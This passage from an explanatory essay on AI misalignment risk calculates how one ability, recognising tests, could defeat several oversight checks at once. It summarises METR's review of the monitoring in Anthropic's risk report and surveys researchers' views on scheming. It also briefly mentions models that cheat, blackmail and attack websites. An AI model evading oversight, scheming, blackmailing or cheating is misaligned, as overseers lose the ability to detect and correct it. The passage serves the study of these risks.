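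0.1 × 0.0081 / (0.1 × 0.0081 + 0.9) ≈ 0.09%

But if one ability, such as recognizing tests, defeats all four checks whenever it defeats one, they miss the goal together 30% of the time. The chance is then

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

which is about 36 times as high. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. By Mowshowitz's account, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that one did.

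In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

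Their agreement that the risk is low therefore doesn't imply that they think the models lack objectives of their own. A model with the wrong goal would also pose a low risk if it had little ability to act on it, but only until its successors became more capable. METR (2026) had already raised doubts about detection in March, when its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

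Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### Where individual researchers stand

The people whose arguments have shaped this debate have stated these positions, some of them several years ago:

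- **Evan Hubinger** said in 2020 that language modelling could produce mesa-optimizers. In 2024 he defended counting arguments in principle but thought it too early to make one effectively.
- **Rohin Shah** doubted the usefulness of talking about mesa-optimization in 2020, but his 2022 work on goal misgeneralization treats unintended goals as a real problem that researchers can study through behaviour.
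- **Alex Turner** still doubts that ordinary RL will by itself make a model want reward, though he thinks such models more likely than he did in 2022.
- **Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope** rejected the counting argument in 2024 and thought scheming very unlikely to emerge by itself.
- **Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares** wrote in 2025 that anything like present training methods will produce AIs whose mature preferences are almost certain to conflict with ours.

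These positions differ partly because people expect different things to happen after a problem appears. In 2020 Shah suggested that alignment problems would show up in real systems well before those systems were powerful enough to take over the world, and considered this a main reason for optimism. Another researcher replied that Yudkowsky seemed to expect the same, but also expected people to patch the problems unsuccessfully. Shah then said the sides might really disagree about whether people who see a problem will understand its cause, and whether people who understand the cause will fix it or only suppress the symptoms.

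As predicted, some problems have since shown up early, in models that cheat, blackmail and attack real websites. Anthropic has proposed causes for these problems, which is a start on the first step. But if METR is right that current methods may not detect a higher risk, a developer could remove the visible misbehaviour without knowing whether the objective behind it had changed.
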